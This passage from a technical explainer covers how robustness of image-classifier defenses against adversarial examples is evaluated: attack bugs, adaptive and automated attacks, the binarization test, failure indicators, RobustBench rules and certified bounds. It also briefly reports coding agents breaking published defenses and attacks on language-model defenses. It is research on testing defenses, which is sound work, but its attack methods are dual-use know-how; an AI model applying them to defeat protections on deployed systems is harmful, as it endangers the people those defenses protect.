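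One hundred images is a very small sample compared with those in the earlier sections. A score of 61.8% on 100 images has a standard error of 4.9 points, and a score of 11.3% has one of 3.2 points. The fall between them is 50.5 points. Since all the attacks used the same images, the standard error of the fall is about 5 points, roughly a tenth of its size. Sampling error matters only for generalizing to other images, so it doesn't affect the fall measured on these 100.

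The individual steps are less certain. Averaging the gradients lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, or about five of the 100 images, and it might have made much less difference on another 100. The final accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. The standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report, mostly between two and three points, measure variation between ten runs of the random defense and do not include variation between sets of images.

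Schlarmann, Croce and Hein evaluated the defense at about the same time with their own attack, based on Auto-PGD. Their attack also used a copy without CrossMax and averaged 100 random draws per gradient. It searched within three times the permitted limit for the first 30% of its steps, within twice the limit for the next 30%, and within the limit itself for the rest. Its strongest version reduced accuracy to 13.8%. Using whichever attack worked better on each image reduced accuracy to 10.9%, only slightly below the 11.3% from the first attack alone, so the two attacks broke mostly the same images. This is some evidence that further tuning would not lower accuracy much more, although both teams used the same basic approach and could have missed the same adversarial examples.

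The first version of the evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, contained a serious bug, which Fort found. Their attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After two stages a pixel could have changed by 16/255, and after ten by 80/255, nearly a third of the full brightness range. Zhang et al. acknowledge in their corrected report that the original attack produced perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected report.

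Many of the original adversarial examples were thus invalid, and the inequality that makes it safe to tune an attack did not apply to them. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues therefore used one program to save the altered images to disk and a separate one to load them and check them against the original images and the original defense. This check doesn't depend on how the attack works. It can even be used on an attack like Schlarmann, Croce and Hein's, which deliberately exceeds the limit during the search, because only the final image has to be within the limit.

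Bugs that make an attack too weak are harder to catch, because a failed search leaves no altered image to check. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which presents a benchmark for attacks, warns against relying on ready-made attack code without validating it thoroughly.

### Thirteen defenses with their own adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack takes time and expertise, and much of the work comes before the attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-evaluated the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Collecting fresh images also takes work, but one set can test every classifier, whereas an adaptive attack may be useful for only one defense.

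Scores from different adaptive attacks are also hard to compare. If one defense keeps 40% accuracy after a graduate student attacks it for a weekend, and another keeps 35% after three experts attack it for a month, the second may well be more robust. Running the same attack on both, such as AutoAttack, does not make the comparison fair if that attack happens to work badly on one of them.

The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries, and developers have little reason to try hard to break their own work. Tramèr and colleagues report that developers tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. Almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but they reduced the accuracy of all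 thirteen defenses substantially below what those papers had claimed. For most of the defenses, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model.

The original attacks were often adaptive only in name, because developers commonly reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier attack papers, which usually presented the successful attack without explaining how it was found or what else had failed. They therefore described their whole process for each defense, from reading the paper to the final attack. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques.

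Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, shows how a tailored attack can be too weak. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers could not run ordinary gradient descent on these rows, so they designed a special attack and also used it for adversarial training. The trained network kept 80% accuracy under their attack. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced the network's accuracy to 30%. In their experiments, a network with ordinary adversarial training kept 47%.

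These cases are a good reason to distrust a defense that has survived only its developers' own adaptive attack. They don't justify preferring standard attacks, since better adaptive attacks revealed the problem. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one way around a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Surviving an adaptive attack can't establish that, but it is stronger evidence when the attackers were skilled, independent and motivated. Adversarial training has survived many such attempts with only small losses, which is much better evidence than a section on adaptive attacks in the paper that introduces a defense.

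### Automating adaptive attacks

If software could design adaptive attacks, they would take less work and depend less on who ran them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that software can't do this, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses. They identified six recurring themes in their attacks, such as finding the component that matters most or changing the loss function. The most common theme, attacking the whole defense or something close to it, applied to only seven of the thirteen.

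That argument rules out a single fixed attack, but a program could still choose between strategies. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used search methods from automated machine learning to find good combinations of existing attacks and settings. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) also let the search modify the defended network.

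Their program first looks for an easier version of the network to attack. It tries removing individual layers, or replacing a layer with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and tests each change with a standard version of Auto-PGD. It uses the simplified network only to generate candidate adversarial images, which it then checks on the original network. Next, it builds a sequence of attacks. For each one, it tries many combinations of algorithm, settings and loss function on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample, and repeats. It selects each new attack for its success on images that the earlier attacks failed to break, so the sequence moves towards the worst result for each image.

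Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defenses. On ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. They say it automates only part of the work, since experts still have to invent new attack components and add them. The dummy-class defense would probably have needed a new component, because attacking it well requires a loss function that treats two outputs as the same class.

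Coding agents, language models that can write and run programs, are not restricted to a fixed list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could break image defenses without human help. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defenses, mostly from the original researchers' code, and 24 simplified ones from an online course. Just running a defense can be difficult. The team selected 211 papers with public code but could reproduce the defenses from only 46, mainly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

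The agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the limit. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its ordinary accuracy. This criterion is fairly crude. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps slightly more than half of its ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack would not count as breaking it. An agent may therefore fail to break a defense simply because the defense is reasonably robust.

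The best agent on the published defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, completed a one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. In one case, the agent replaced a component it could not differentiate with a made-up gradient that added up the pixel values. When a defense had gradients that did not help find an attack, the agent never found a way around the problem, although human attackers had been doing so since at least 2018. Some failures had little to do with robustness. None of the tested agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked.

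In the later conference version of the same paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and an ensemble of agents broke 37%, compared with 87% of the simplified ones. Coding agents have improved considerably since then, so current ones could probably break more. Agents can also discover new attack algorithms, as they did in *Claudini* when given a library of more than 30 earlier methods, although their targets were language models, not image classifiers.

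Agents have broken published defenses by writing code for them, without a person designing each attack, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all. But even the ensemble failed on most of the published defenses, whereas Tramèr and colleagues succeeded on all thirteen that they attacked, so software had not replaced expert attackers by 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, describes the method that had worked best against most image defenses as a person writing code for a specific defense and a computer running it.

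Automation would also make it possible to overfit to an adaptive attack. In the March 2025 version of AutoAdvExBench, running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At that price, a team could attack every version of a defense during development. This would expose many weak designs before publication. But if the team kept revising the defense until the agent failed, the final version might still have a weakness that the agent cannot find. The team would then need a different attacker for its final evaluation.

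## Tests of attack strength, entry rules and certified bounds

An attack may fail on a defense because the defense is robust or because the attack is too weak. To help tell which, an evaluator can run the same attack on a similar model that is known to have adversarial examples. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust.

### Planting an adversarial example

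Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini built such a test, the binarization test, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It keeps every layer of the defense except the last. For each test image, it then trains a new last layer that separates only two classes:

1. Draw random images from the allowed region around the test image, usually 999 of them, all slightly inside the limit. Together with the test image, they form the first class.
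2. Draw one image from a corner of the region, where every pixel value has changed by the full limit. It forms the second class.
3. Run all the images through the retained layers and train a linear layer to separate the two classes without error. If this is impossible, skip the test image.
4. Run the defense's original attack on the new classifier, starting from the test image, and record whether it finds an image that the classifier puts in the second class.

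The corner image is within the limit and gets a different label from the test image, so at least one adversarial example exists. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds one. The retained layers still contain most of what might make gradients misleading. The test rescales the new layer's weights so its outputs cover the same range as the original logits, because some weak attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.

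A high score doesn't show that an attack is strong if the planted example is easy to find by chance. The test therefore also runs an attack that tries random points in the allowed region, about as many as the real attack examines. Evaluators can make the test harder by drawing more images for the first class or by moving the dividing line closer to the corner image. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the real attack almost always succeeds. If the random attack then succeeds about as often, the real attack has not passed the test.

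The test was tried on thirteen published defenses whose original evaluations were all flawed. It used 512 CIFAR-10 images and a passing score of 0.95. Eleven of the original attacks failed the test. Two of the defenses had not been broken before, and for both the test led to a better attack. On a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 1.0 and lowered the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

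The other was a defense by Yang and colleagues designed to detect and reject adversarial examples. A successful attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, so the evaluator runs two tests. In one, the planted example escapes detection, while in the other it triggers the detector and the attack has to find an image that does the same. An attack that doesn't account for the detector will usually fail at least one test. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack designed to also avoid detection scored 0.99 and cut the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

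Two attacks wrongly passed the test. One tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because its two-class model always labels the starting image correctly. For the other attack, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

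A failed test shows that the evaluation provides little evidence of the defense's robustness, not that the defense is weak. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defenses also failed it, perhaps because even better attacks exist. The planted example may also be harder to find than the defense's real adversarial examples.

A planted adversarial example can also be easier to find than a real one. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on Ensemble Everything Everywhere with its original evaluation code, and the attack passed only 60% of the time. On the real defense, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about a third as much as the strongest adaptive attack did, so a score of 60% on planted examples does not mean an attack finds 60% of the real ones.

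These experiments include neither the differentiable front end nor the dummy-class defense, but the test's design suggests what would happen with each. The test keeps the front end, which would probably make PGD fail there too, and the low score would be a warning. The test replaces the last layer, which outputs the dummy classes, so AutoAttack would be run on an ordinary two-class model. It could pass the test easily and still fail on the real defense.

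An evaluator could avoid this by giving the new layer dummy classes of its own. Zimmermann and colleagues made similar changes for two defenses with unusual last layers, and say that a new kind of defense may need its own version of the test. But the evaluator must first recognize that the last layer matters, which takes some of the same understanding as designing an adaptive attack.

### Symptoms of a failed search

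An evaluator can also look for signs of trouble while an attack is running on the original defense. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six measurements for this and suggest a fix for each:

| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Use a smooth substitute for the component when computing gradients |
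| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the attack's total progress on the loss comes in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
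| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the complete defense | Include the whole defense in the attack's objective |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss function |

The third indicator detects a simple programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. The first four fixes are fairly mechanical. The last two require the evaluator to understand the defense, and Pintor and colleagues do not claim to automate them.

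Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defenses, with 100 images each. Other researchers had already shown that the evaluations of six of them were flawed. Pintor and colleagues added the seventh, which detects and rejects adversarial examples, to show that the indicators also work on defenses of that kind. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Fixing the evaluations reduced the defenses' accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The k-winners-take-all network had the 9% accuracy, and its fixed evaluation still triggered two indicators. Those warnings were correct, because other attacks have reduced that network's accuracy further. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and neither evaluation triggered an indicator.

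The indicators also show when a standard attack is unsuitable. On another defense that detects attacks, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 3% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 68% with the logit ratio loss. With the logit ratio loss, the attack failed on seven of ten images even when it could change them without limit. That failure would have given an evaluator who had run only this version a clear reason to try another loss.

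But a warning can be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on perturbation size against six other defenses, five of them from RobustBench, and it failed on at least two of ten images for each. They concluded that the evaluations of all six were unreliable. The failures show that the search can get stuck, but not that it misses adversarial examples within 8/255. Auto-PGD sets its first step according to the limit, so an unlimited search may behave very differently from one close to the original image. The five RobustBench models use adversarial training, which has survived many attacks with only small losses, so some of the warnings may be false alarms.

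Carlini and colleagues recommend simpler checks that need no special software:

- PGD with many steps should break at least as many images as a one-step attack.
- Raising the perturbation limit should never make an attack less successful.
- An attack with no limit should always succeed, if only by replacing the image with one from another class.
- Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't, and very few images should resist the first kind but not the second.
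- Doubling the number of steps should not break many more images.

No defense can do better than guessing if an attacker may change every pixel value by 0.5. The attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, and the classifier must then give them all the same label. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that limit has therefore missed adversarial examples.

The staircase defense described earlier shows why an evaluator needs more than one check. When PGD starts from the original image, the zero gradient keeps it there, whatever the number of steps or the perturbation limit. PGD still passes three checks, because it does no worse than FGSM, its success rate never falls as the limit rises, and doubling the steps doesn't change the result. Only the unlimited attack and the comparison with a gradient-free attack reveal the problem.

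Those two checks would also detect the problem with the differentiable front end. Boytsov and colleagues' models kept some accuracy even when attacks could change the images without limit, and a single network with a front end resisted PGD but not Square Attack. The first indicator in the table would probably miss this problem, because the front end's gradients exist and are not zero.

The transfer-failure indicator is the most useful one for the dummy-class defense. The defense's standard evaluation leaves out the final conversion of dummy classes to real ones, so it in effect attacks a substitute for the complete defense. An attack that moves a cat image into the "dummy cat" class fools the substitute but not the defense, and the indicator measures this kind of failure. The suggested fix is to attack the complete defense, as Yu and colleagues later did. Comparing Square Attack with the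 gradient attacks might not reveal the problem, because all of them would search for images that meet the same wrong condition.

These checks can show that an evaluation has a known problem, but a defense can pass them all and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and say some of the strongest known defenses do not satisfy every item. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

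### Screening before an attack

Running a full set of attacks takes time. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an April 2026 preprint, describes software that screens a model first. Talluri claims that the screening detects gradient masking with 92% success. He also claims that a second measure, based on how well the network's internal features separate the classes, ranks models much as AutoAttack does, in about a thirtieth of the time.

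These are the preprint's own figures, and the evidence for them is weak. The 92% appears to mean 11 of 12 configurations that were known to mask gradients, and Talluri chose the detection threshold to catch at least 92% of those same 12. Because the threshold was selected on the test data, the success rate on new defenses could be much lower. The preprint's abstract instead describes the 92% as the share of warnings that were correct, which would depend on how often the software gives false alarms.

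The main signal is questionable because it treats an average gradient size above 0.1 as a sign of masking, but the staircase defense has a gradient of zero and would not trigger it. The software uses two further signals and gives a warning when at least two of the three are positive. For the staircase, the second signal, the difference between attacks with and without gradients, would be positive, but the third, the gradient's sensitivity to noise, would not. The software would therefore probably miss one of the simplest forms of masking.

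Talluri bases the ranking claim on ten RobustBench models and reports a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's ranking (1 means identical rankings), although the scores listed in the preprint give about 0.87. Either figure shows close agreement. But a measure that agreed perfectly with AutoAttack would also reproduce its mistakes, and the ten models don't include a defense that AutoAttack is known to overrate, so the comparison can't show whether the faster measure would detect one.

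### RobustBench's entry rules and reliability flag

RobustBench uses the same main attack on every model, so developers have an incentive to build defenses that defeat that attack. Croce and colleagues call this "overadaptation" and try to limit it by restricting which models may enter, flagging doubtful results, and inviting other researchers to attack the entries.

The entry rules exclude three kinds of classifier:

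- Classifiers whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values. Gradient attacks fail on them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- Classifiers with any randomness in their predictions. The same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the noise makes standard attacks less effective.
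- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem every time they label an image. Computing gradients through this process is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues observe that defenses of these kinds, unless they come with a proof, often make attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard by excluding defenses that might be good, and they plan to relax the rules if reliable standard attacks become available. Developers must also publish a paper and normally share the trained model.

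The rules exclude the staircase defense and the random ensembles, but not the k-winners-take-all network, which usually has nonzero gradients. That network is the reason for the reliability flag. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, and using 30 random starts instead of one lowered it further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient attacks achieved, which on 10,000 images means more than 20 images that only Square Attack broke.

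Pintor and colleagues object that the flag depends on Square Attack succeeding, although finding adversarial examples is usually harder without gradients. If a defense resists both kinds of attack, the flag gives no warning. Their own indicators can detect many of the same problems by examining only the gradient attacks, which saves the computation Square Attack requires.

A single network with the differentiable front end satisfies all three rules, but its AutoAttack score would be at most about 1%, because Square Attack alone reduces its accuracy to that level. The large difference between Square Attack and the gradient attacks would probably also trigger the flag. Boytsov and colleagues needed a random ensemble to defeat Square Attack as well, and the rules exclude random ensembles. The rules and AutoAttack each stop a version of the defense that the other might miss.

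The dummy-class defense is less straightforward. Its network is deterministic, has useful gradients, and does not solve an optimization problem when it labels an image. However, RobustBench scores the class with the highest output, so the developers would have to build the final conversion from dummy to real classes into the model. Without this step, every dummy prediction would count as an error and the robust accuracy would be low.

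If the model returned only the converted label, its gradients would be zero and the first rule would exclude it. If it returned the larger of the real and dummy outputs for each class, it would satisfy the rules, but AutoAttack would then be trying to change the final label, as it should. Requiring one output per real class could therefore prevent the most obvious form of this overestimate, even though none of the three rules mentions it. The flag might still miss an attack that was too weak.

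For such cases, RobustBench depends on other researchers to submit stronger attacks for its "best known" column, which works only if someone makes the effort. Croce and colleagues say that an earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and did not receive enough of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them.

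### A proof as a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter a correct prediction on a particular image. Certified accuracy, the share of evaluation images with such a proof, does not depend on how well an attack searches. If $C(S)$ is the certified accuracy on images $S$, then

$$C(S)\;\le\;R(S)\;\le\;M(S,a)$$

for a deterministic classifier, provided that the proof and the attack use the same limit.

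Suppose a defense has 40% certified accuracy and 60% measured robust accuracy on 10,000 images. The proofs cover 4,000 images, and the model misclassifies another 4,000, either before or after the attack. The remaining 2,000 have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, and the attack gap is at most 20 points. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof method can raise the lower one. If an image has both a certificate and a valid adversarial example, there is a bug in the proof software or the attack.

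In the simplest case, a proof is arithmetic. Suppose the correct class leads by $0.5-3a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are changes to two pixels of at most 0.1 in either direction. The smallest possible lead is $0.5-0.3-0.1=0.1$, so no allowed change can alter the prediction. For a deep network, one approach is to calculate the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. This can make the proof too pessimistic. Suppose the lead is $0.15+p-q$, and that $p$ and $q$ both equal $1+a$. The lead is always 0.15. But if the proof uses only the fact that $p$ and $q$ each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the lower bound on the lead is $0.15+0.9-1.1=-0.05$, and the image can't be certified.

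On large networks, this pessimism can make the lower bound much too low, especially if developers did not train the network to make proofs easier. RobustBench therefore does not calculate certified accuracy for its entries. The small network described at the beginning is unusual in having only 0.4 points between its proven and measured accuracy. A wide bracket can also make it impossible to rank two defenses. If one defense's accuracy is between 40% and 60% and another's is between 45% and 50%, either could be better.

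Some methods, such as randomized smoothing, give a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of a strict proof. For each prediction, the network must classify many noisy copies of the image, often about a thousand, and the share of votes for the winning class determines how large a change to the image the prediction can withstand. Proof software can also contain bugs, and Talluri cites *SoundnessBench*, which revealed some in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

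Neither the front end nor the dummy classes can inflate certified accuracy if the proof is valid. Yu and colleagues found adversarial examples that reduced one dummy-class network's accuracy to 29.52%, so no valid method could certify more than that on the same images, even if nobody understood how the defense worked.

A certificate applies only to the image it was calculated for, and Carlini and colleagues point out that users care about other images. Publishing whichever version of a defense has the highest certified accuracy therefore introduces the same selection bias as choosing by measured robust accuracy.

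In an extreme case, a classifier that memorizes the evaluation images has a certified accuracy of 100% on those images but fails on most new ones. The accuracy can be certified because anyone who reads the classifier's code can prove that no allowed change to a stored image alters the label.

To learn how well the defense works on new images, developers need certificates for images they did not use to choose it. If 37% of 10,000 such images have certificates, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The developers can then claim with about 95% confidence that robust accuracy over the whole distribution is at least 36%, whatever attacks anyone invents later.

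## Cases in which the two failures are hard to separate

An evaluator can tell selection bias from an attack gap by changing the images and the attack separately, as in the crossed table of scores for defenses P and Q. This is harder when images and attack come as a single package, when researchers have tuned the attack instead of the defense, or when the model's answers are partly random.

### A saved file of adversarial images

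A quick way to test a defense is to run it on adversarial images already made for another model. Each of these fixes both the test image and the attack's output.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, built two files of this kind, one from CIFAR-10 and one from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained an ordinary network on each dataset, then used a single gradient step to alter test images that it classified correctly. The files contain altered images that the networks misclassified, 1,712 for CIFAR-10 and 1,203 for MNIST. The researchers then retrained the networks with an early form of adversarial training that used the same kind of one-step attack. They did this three times, each time with a different norm for measuring the size of the perturbation (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes).

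| Accuracy (%) | MNIST test set | MNIST file | CIFAR-10 test set | CIFAR-10 file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.09 | 0 | 90.79 | 0 |
| Retrained, L1 | 99.16 | 33.83 | 91.11 | 56.31 |
| Retrained, L2 | 99.28 | 76.55 | 91.04 | 59.92 |
| Retrained, L-infinity | 99.33 | 79.96 | 91.36 | 65.01 |

The original networks score zero because the files contain only images that fooled them. A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would probably score above zero, since some perturbations would not fool it. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 65.01% is due to adversarial training.

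The files also contain few failures. The L-infinity network got 599 of the 1,712 CIFAR-10 items wrong. Even if these came from 599 different photographs that it classified correctly before the alteration, adding them to the images it misclassifies unaltered would give known failures on only about 15% of the 10,000 test images. Its true robust accuracy could then be anywhere from zero to about 85%.

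Testing on a saved file fills only the crossed table's cell for old images and the old attack. An evaluator could take new photographs, attack the original network with the same single step, and test the retrained networks on the resulting images. This would fill the cell for new images and the old attack and expose a team that had trained on the file or used it to choose between designs. But it would not expose a defense that resists only perturbations made for another network. The guided denoiser, for example, would probably have kept its 75% accuracy on new photographs attacked the same way, although it had no robustness to a direct attack. To fill the other two cells, the evaluator has to attack each defense directly with a stronger search.

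Shaham and colleagues did part of this by also running the one-step attack on each network's own gradients, with perturbations of various sizes. They found the retrained networks more robust than the originals. This attack did not depend on another network's weaknesses, but the retrained networks had trained against the same kind of attack, so the test could not have revealed catastrophic overfitting. Their work predates AutoAttack by five years, so it is better read as a record of early practice than as a test to copy. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in evaluations that test language-model defenses on fixed sets of prompts.

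### A checkpoint chosen under a weak attack

Developers tend to publish a checkpoint from before adversarial training ends because of robust overfitting. If they choose it by its score under a weak attack on the test images, selection bias and an attack gap can both inflate that score.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported results that help separate the two failures in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and defined the best checkpoint as the one with the highest test accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10). They ran stronger attacks, including 1,000-step PGD (PGD-1000) and AutoAttack, on the best and final checkpoints. They also tried temporal ensembling, which penalizes a network if its prediction for an attacked training image differs from a running average of its earlier predictions for that image. Their figures are averages over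 three training runs.

| Accuracy (%) | PGD-10 | PGD-1000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, best checkpoint | 52.62 | 51.26 | 47.85 |
| Standard adversarial training, final checkpoint | 44.91 | 42.72 | 41.62 |
| With temporal ensembling, best checkpoint | 55.74 | 54.54 | 50.37 |
| With temporal ensembling, final checkpoint | 54.82 | 53.01 | 49.36 |

With standard adversarial training, replacing PGD-10 with PGD-1000 lowers accuracy by 1.36 points at the best checkpoint and 2.19 at the final one. Replacing the best checkpoint with the final one lowers accuracy by 7.71 points under PGD-10 and 8.54 under PGD-1000. The choice of checkpoint therefore affects accuracy much more than the extra PGD steps do. With AutoAttack, the gap between attacks is larger, at least 4.77 points for the best checkpoint, but that checkpoint still scores 6.23 points higher than the final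 one.

None of these differences measures selection bias. The 7.71-point difference is between two networks tested on the same images, and most of it is probably robust overfitting, which would also appear on new images. If choosing the best checkpoint on the test set had raised its score by half a point under every attack, the table would look just as plausible. The results fill only the two cells for old images in the crossed table.

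Selection might also have favored a checkpoint whose adversarial examples PGD-10 happened to miss. In that case, a stronger attack should lower the best checkpoint's accuracy by an unusually large amount. AutoAttack lowers it by 4.77 points, compared with 3.29 for the final checkpoint, but PGD-1000 lowers the final checkpoint's accuracy more. The two checkpoints are also many training steps apart and may differ in other ways that affect an attack, so comparing them can't show whether selection had this effect. Comparing the best checkpoint with those immediately before and after it would be more informative.

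To avoid both errors, a team needs validation images for choosing the checkpoint and a strong attack for scoring it. Rice and colleagues' experiment with held-out images, described earlier, suggests that the first change would lower the score by only a few tenths of a point. The second can change which method looks best. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Dong and colleagues compared the best checkpoints of standard adversarial training and TRADES:

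| Accuracy on SVHN (%) | PGD-10 | PGD-1000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 54.51 | 52.22 | 46.61 |
| TRADES | 59.50 | 52.78 | 40.36 |

TRADES is five points ahead under PGD-10 but six points behind under AutoAttack. A team that relied on PGD-10 would have chosen TRADES, the less robust network, and would probably have made the same choice with new test images.

Rice and colleagues also used ten-step PGD in their experiments on preventing robust overfitting, and explained that they did not need the strongest possible attack for this. Ten-step PGD is reasonable for studying how robustness changes during training, where a large fall is visible under any decent attack. It is riskier for comparing methods whose robust accuracies are a few points apart.

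Temporal ensembling also helps because it makes the choice of checkpoint less important. Its final checkpoint has 49.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.85% for the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training. Choosing a checkpoint on the test images could have inflated only the second figure, so it can't explain the advantage. The advantage could still include some selection bias if the team tuned the method's settings on those images.

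### Attacks tuned on a few well-known defenses

For years, many researchers who proposed a new attack tested it on the same two defenses, the public networks of Mądry and colleagues and those trained with TRADES. Croce and colleagues warn that after so many evaluations, some attacks may already overfit to these defenses.

The defenses' measured accuracies are still valid upper bounds, but claims about the attack may be exaggerated. If a team tries 50 versions of an attack on Mądry and colleagues' network and publishes the one that makes the network misclassify the most images, some of that version's advantage over older attacks may be specific to that network.

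One attack's advantage over another is often tiny. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the two best attacks on a public leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000. The second and third differed by 0.04 points, or four images. Suppose the best attack breaks ten images that the second misses, and the second breaks seven that the best misses. The difference of three images then has a standard error of about four, so the order could easily change on another set of images.

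Testing both attacks on fresh images would show which is better against this one network. Even with more images, the test would not show which is better against other defenses, because the sample size for a claim about defenses in general is the number of defenses, which here is one.

In the crossed table, the new attack would slightly lower the familiar network's score on both new and old images. Another defense's score might not fall at all, even if that defense had many adversarial examples. For instance, researchers might have tuned the attack's step size for the relatively smooth loss of an adversarially trained network, and the attack might then get stuck on a defense with more erratic gradients. An evaluator who trusted the attack because of its reputation would conclude that the defense had a small attack gap when it had a large one.

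The remedy is to hold out defenses instead of images. Researchers can tune an attack on some defenses, stop changing it, and then test it on others. If a new attack were only as good as an old one, it would have about a 1% chance of beating the old one on at least nine of ten independent defenses. RobustBench offers downloadable models partly for this purpose, and it had more than 80 when Croce and colleagues described it.

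However, those models were far from independent. All were variations of two closely related architectures, and RobustBench's entry rules exclude several kinds of defense. An attack that does well on the whole collection is probably strong against adversarially trained networks, but it could still fail on defenses like the dummy-class defense. Researchers can also overfit to the collection if they tune on all of it.

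### Lucky draws against a randomized model

Some defenses add random noise each time they classify an image. If an attacker tries many perturbations and keeps any that fool the model once, some of those successes will be due to the noise.

For a randomized model, a natural definition of true robust accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\Pr_r\big[f(x_i+\delta;\,r)=y_i\big],$$

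where $r$ is the noise. The attacker chooses the perturbation that fools the model most often but has to choose it before seeing the noise.

Suppose there are 100 images. For 20 of them, the attack finds perturbations that fool the model 80% of the time. For the other 80, no allowed perturbation fools it more than 10% of the time, and the model makes just as many mistakes on the unaltered images. If the attack has found the best perturbations for the first 20, the true robust accuracy is

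$$\frac{20\times 0.2+80\times 0.9}{100}=76\%.$$

Now suppose the attack tries ten perturbations per image and runs the model once on each. The evaluator counts an image as broken if any of the ten runs gives a wrong label. Nearly all of the first 20 images will count as broken. For each of the other 80, the chance that all ten runs are correct is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so about 52 of them will count as broken too. The reported accuracy will be about 28%, which is 48 points too low.

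To correct this, the evaluator can save one perturbed image for each original and run the model on it again with new noise. On average, the model will correctly classify 4 of the first 20 images and 72 of the other 80, which gives the correct accuracy of 76%. A single new run has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points in this example, and averaging ten runs reduces that to about one point.

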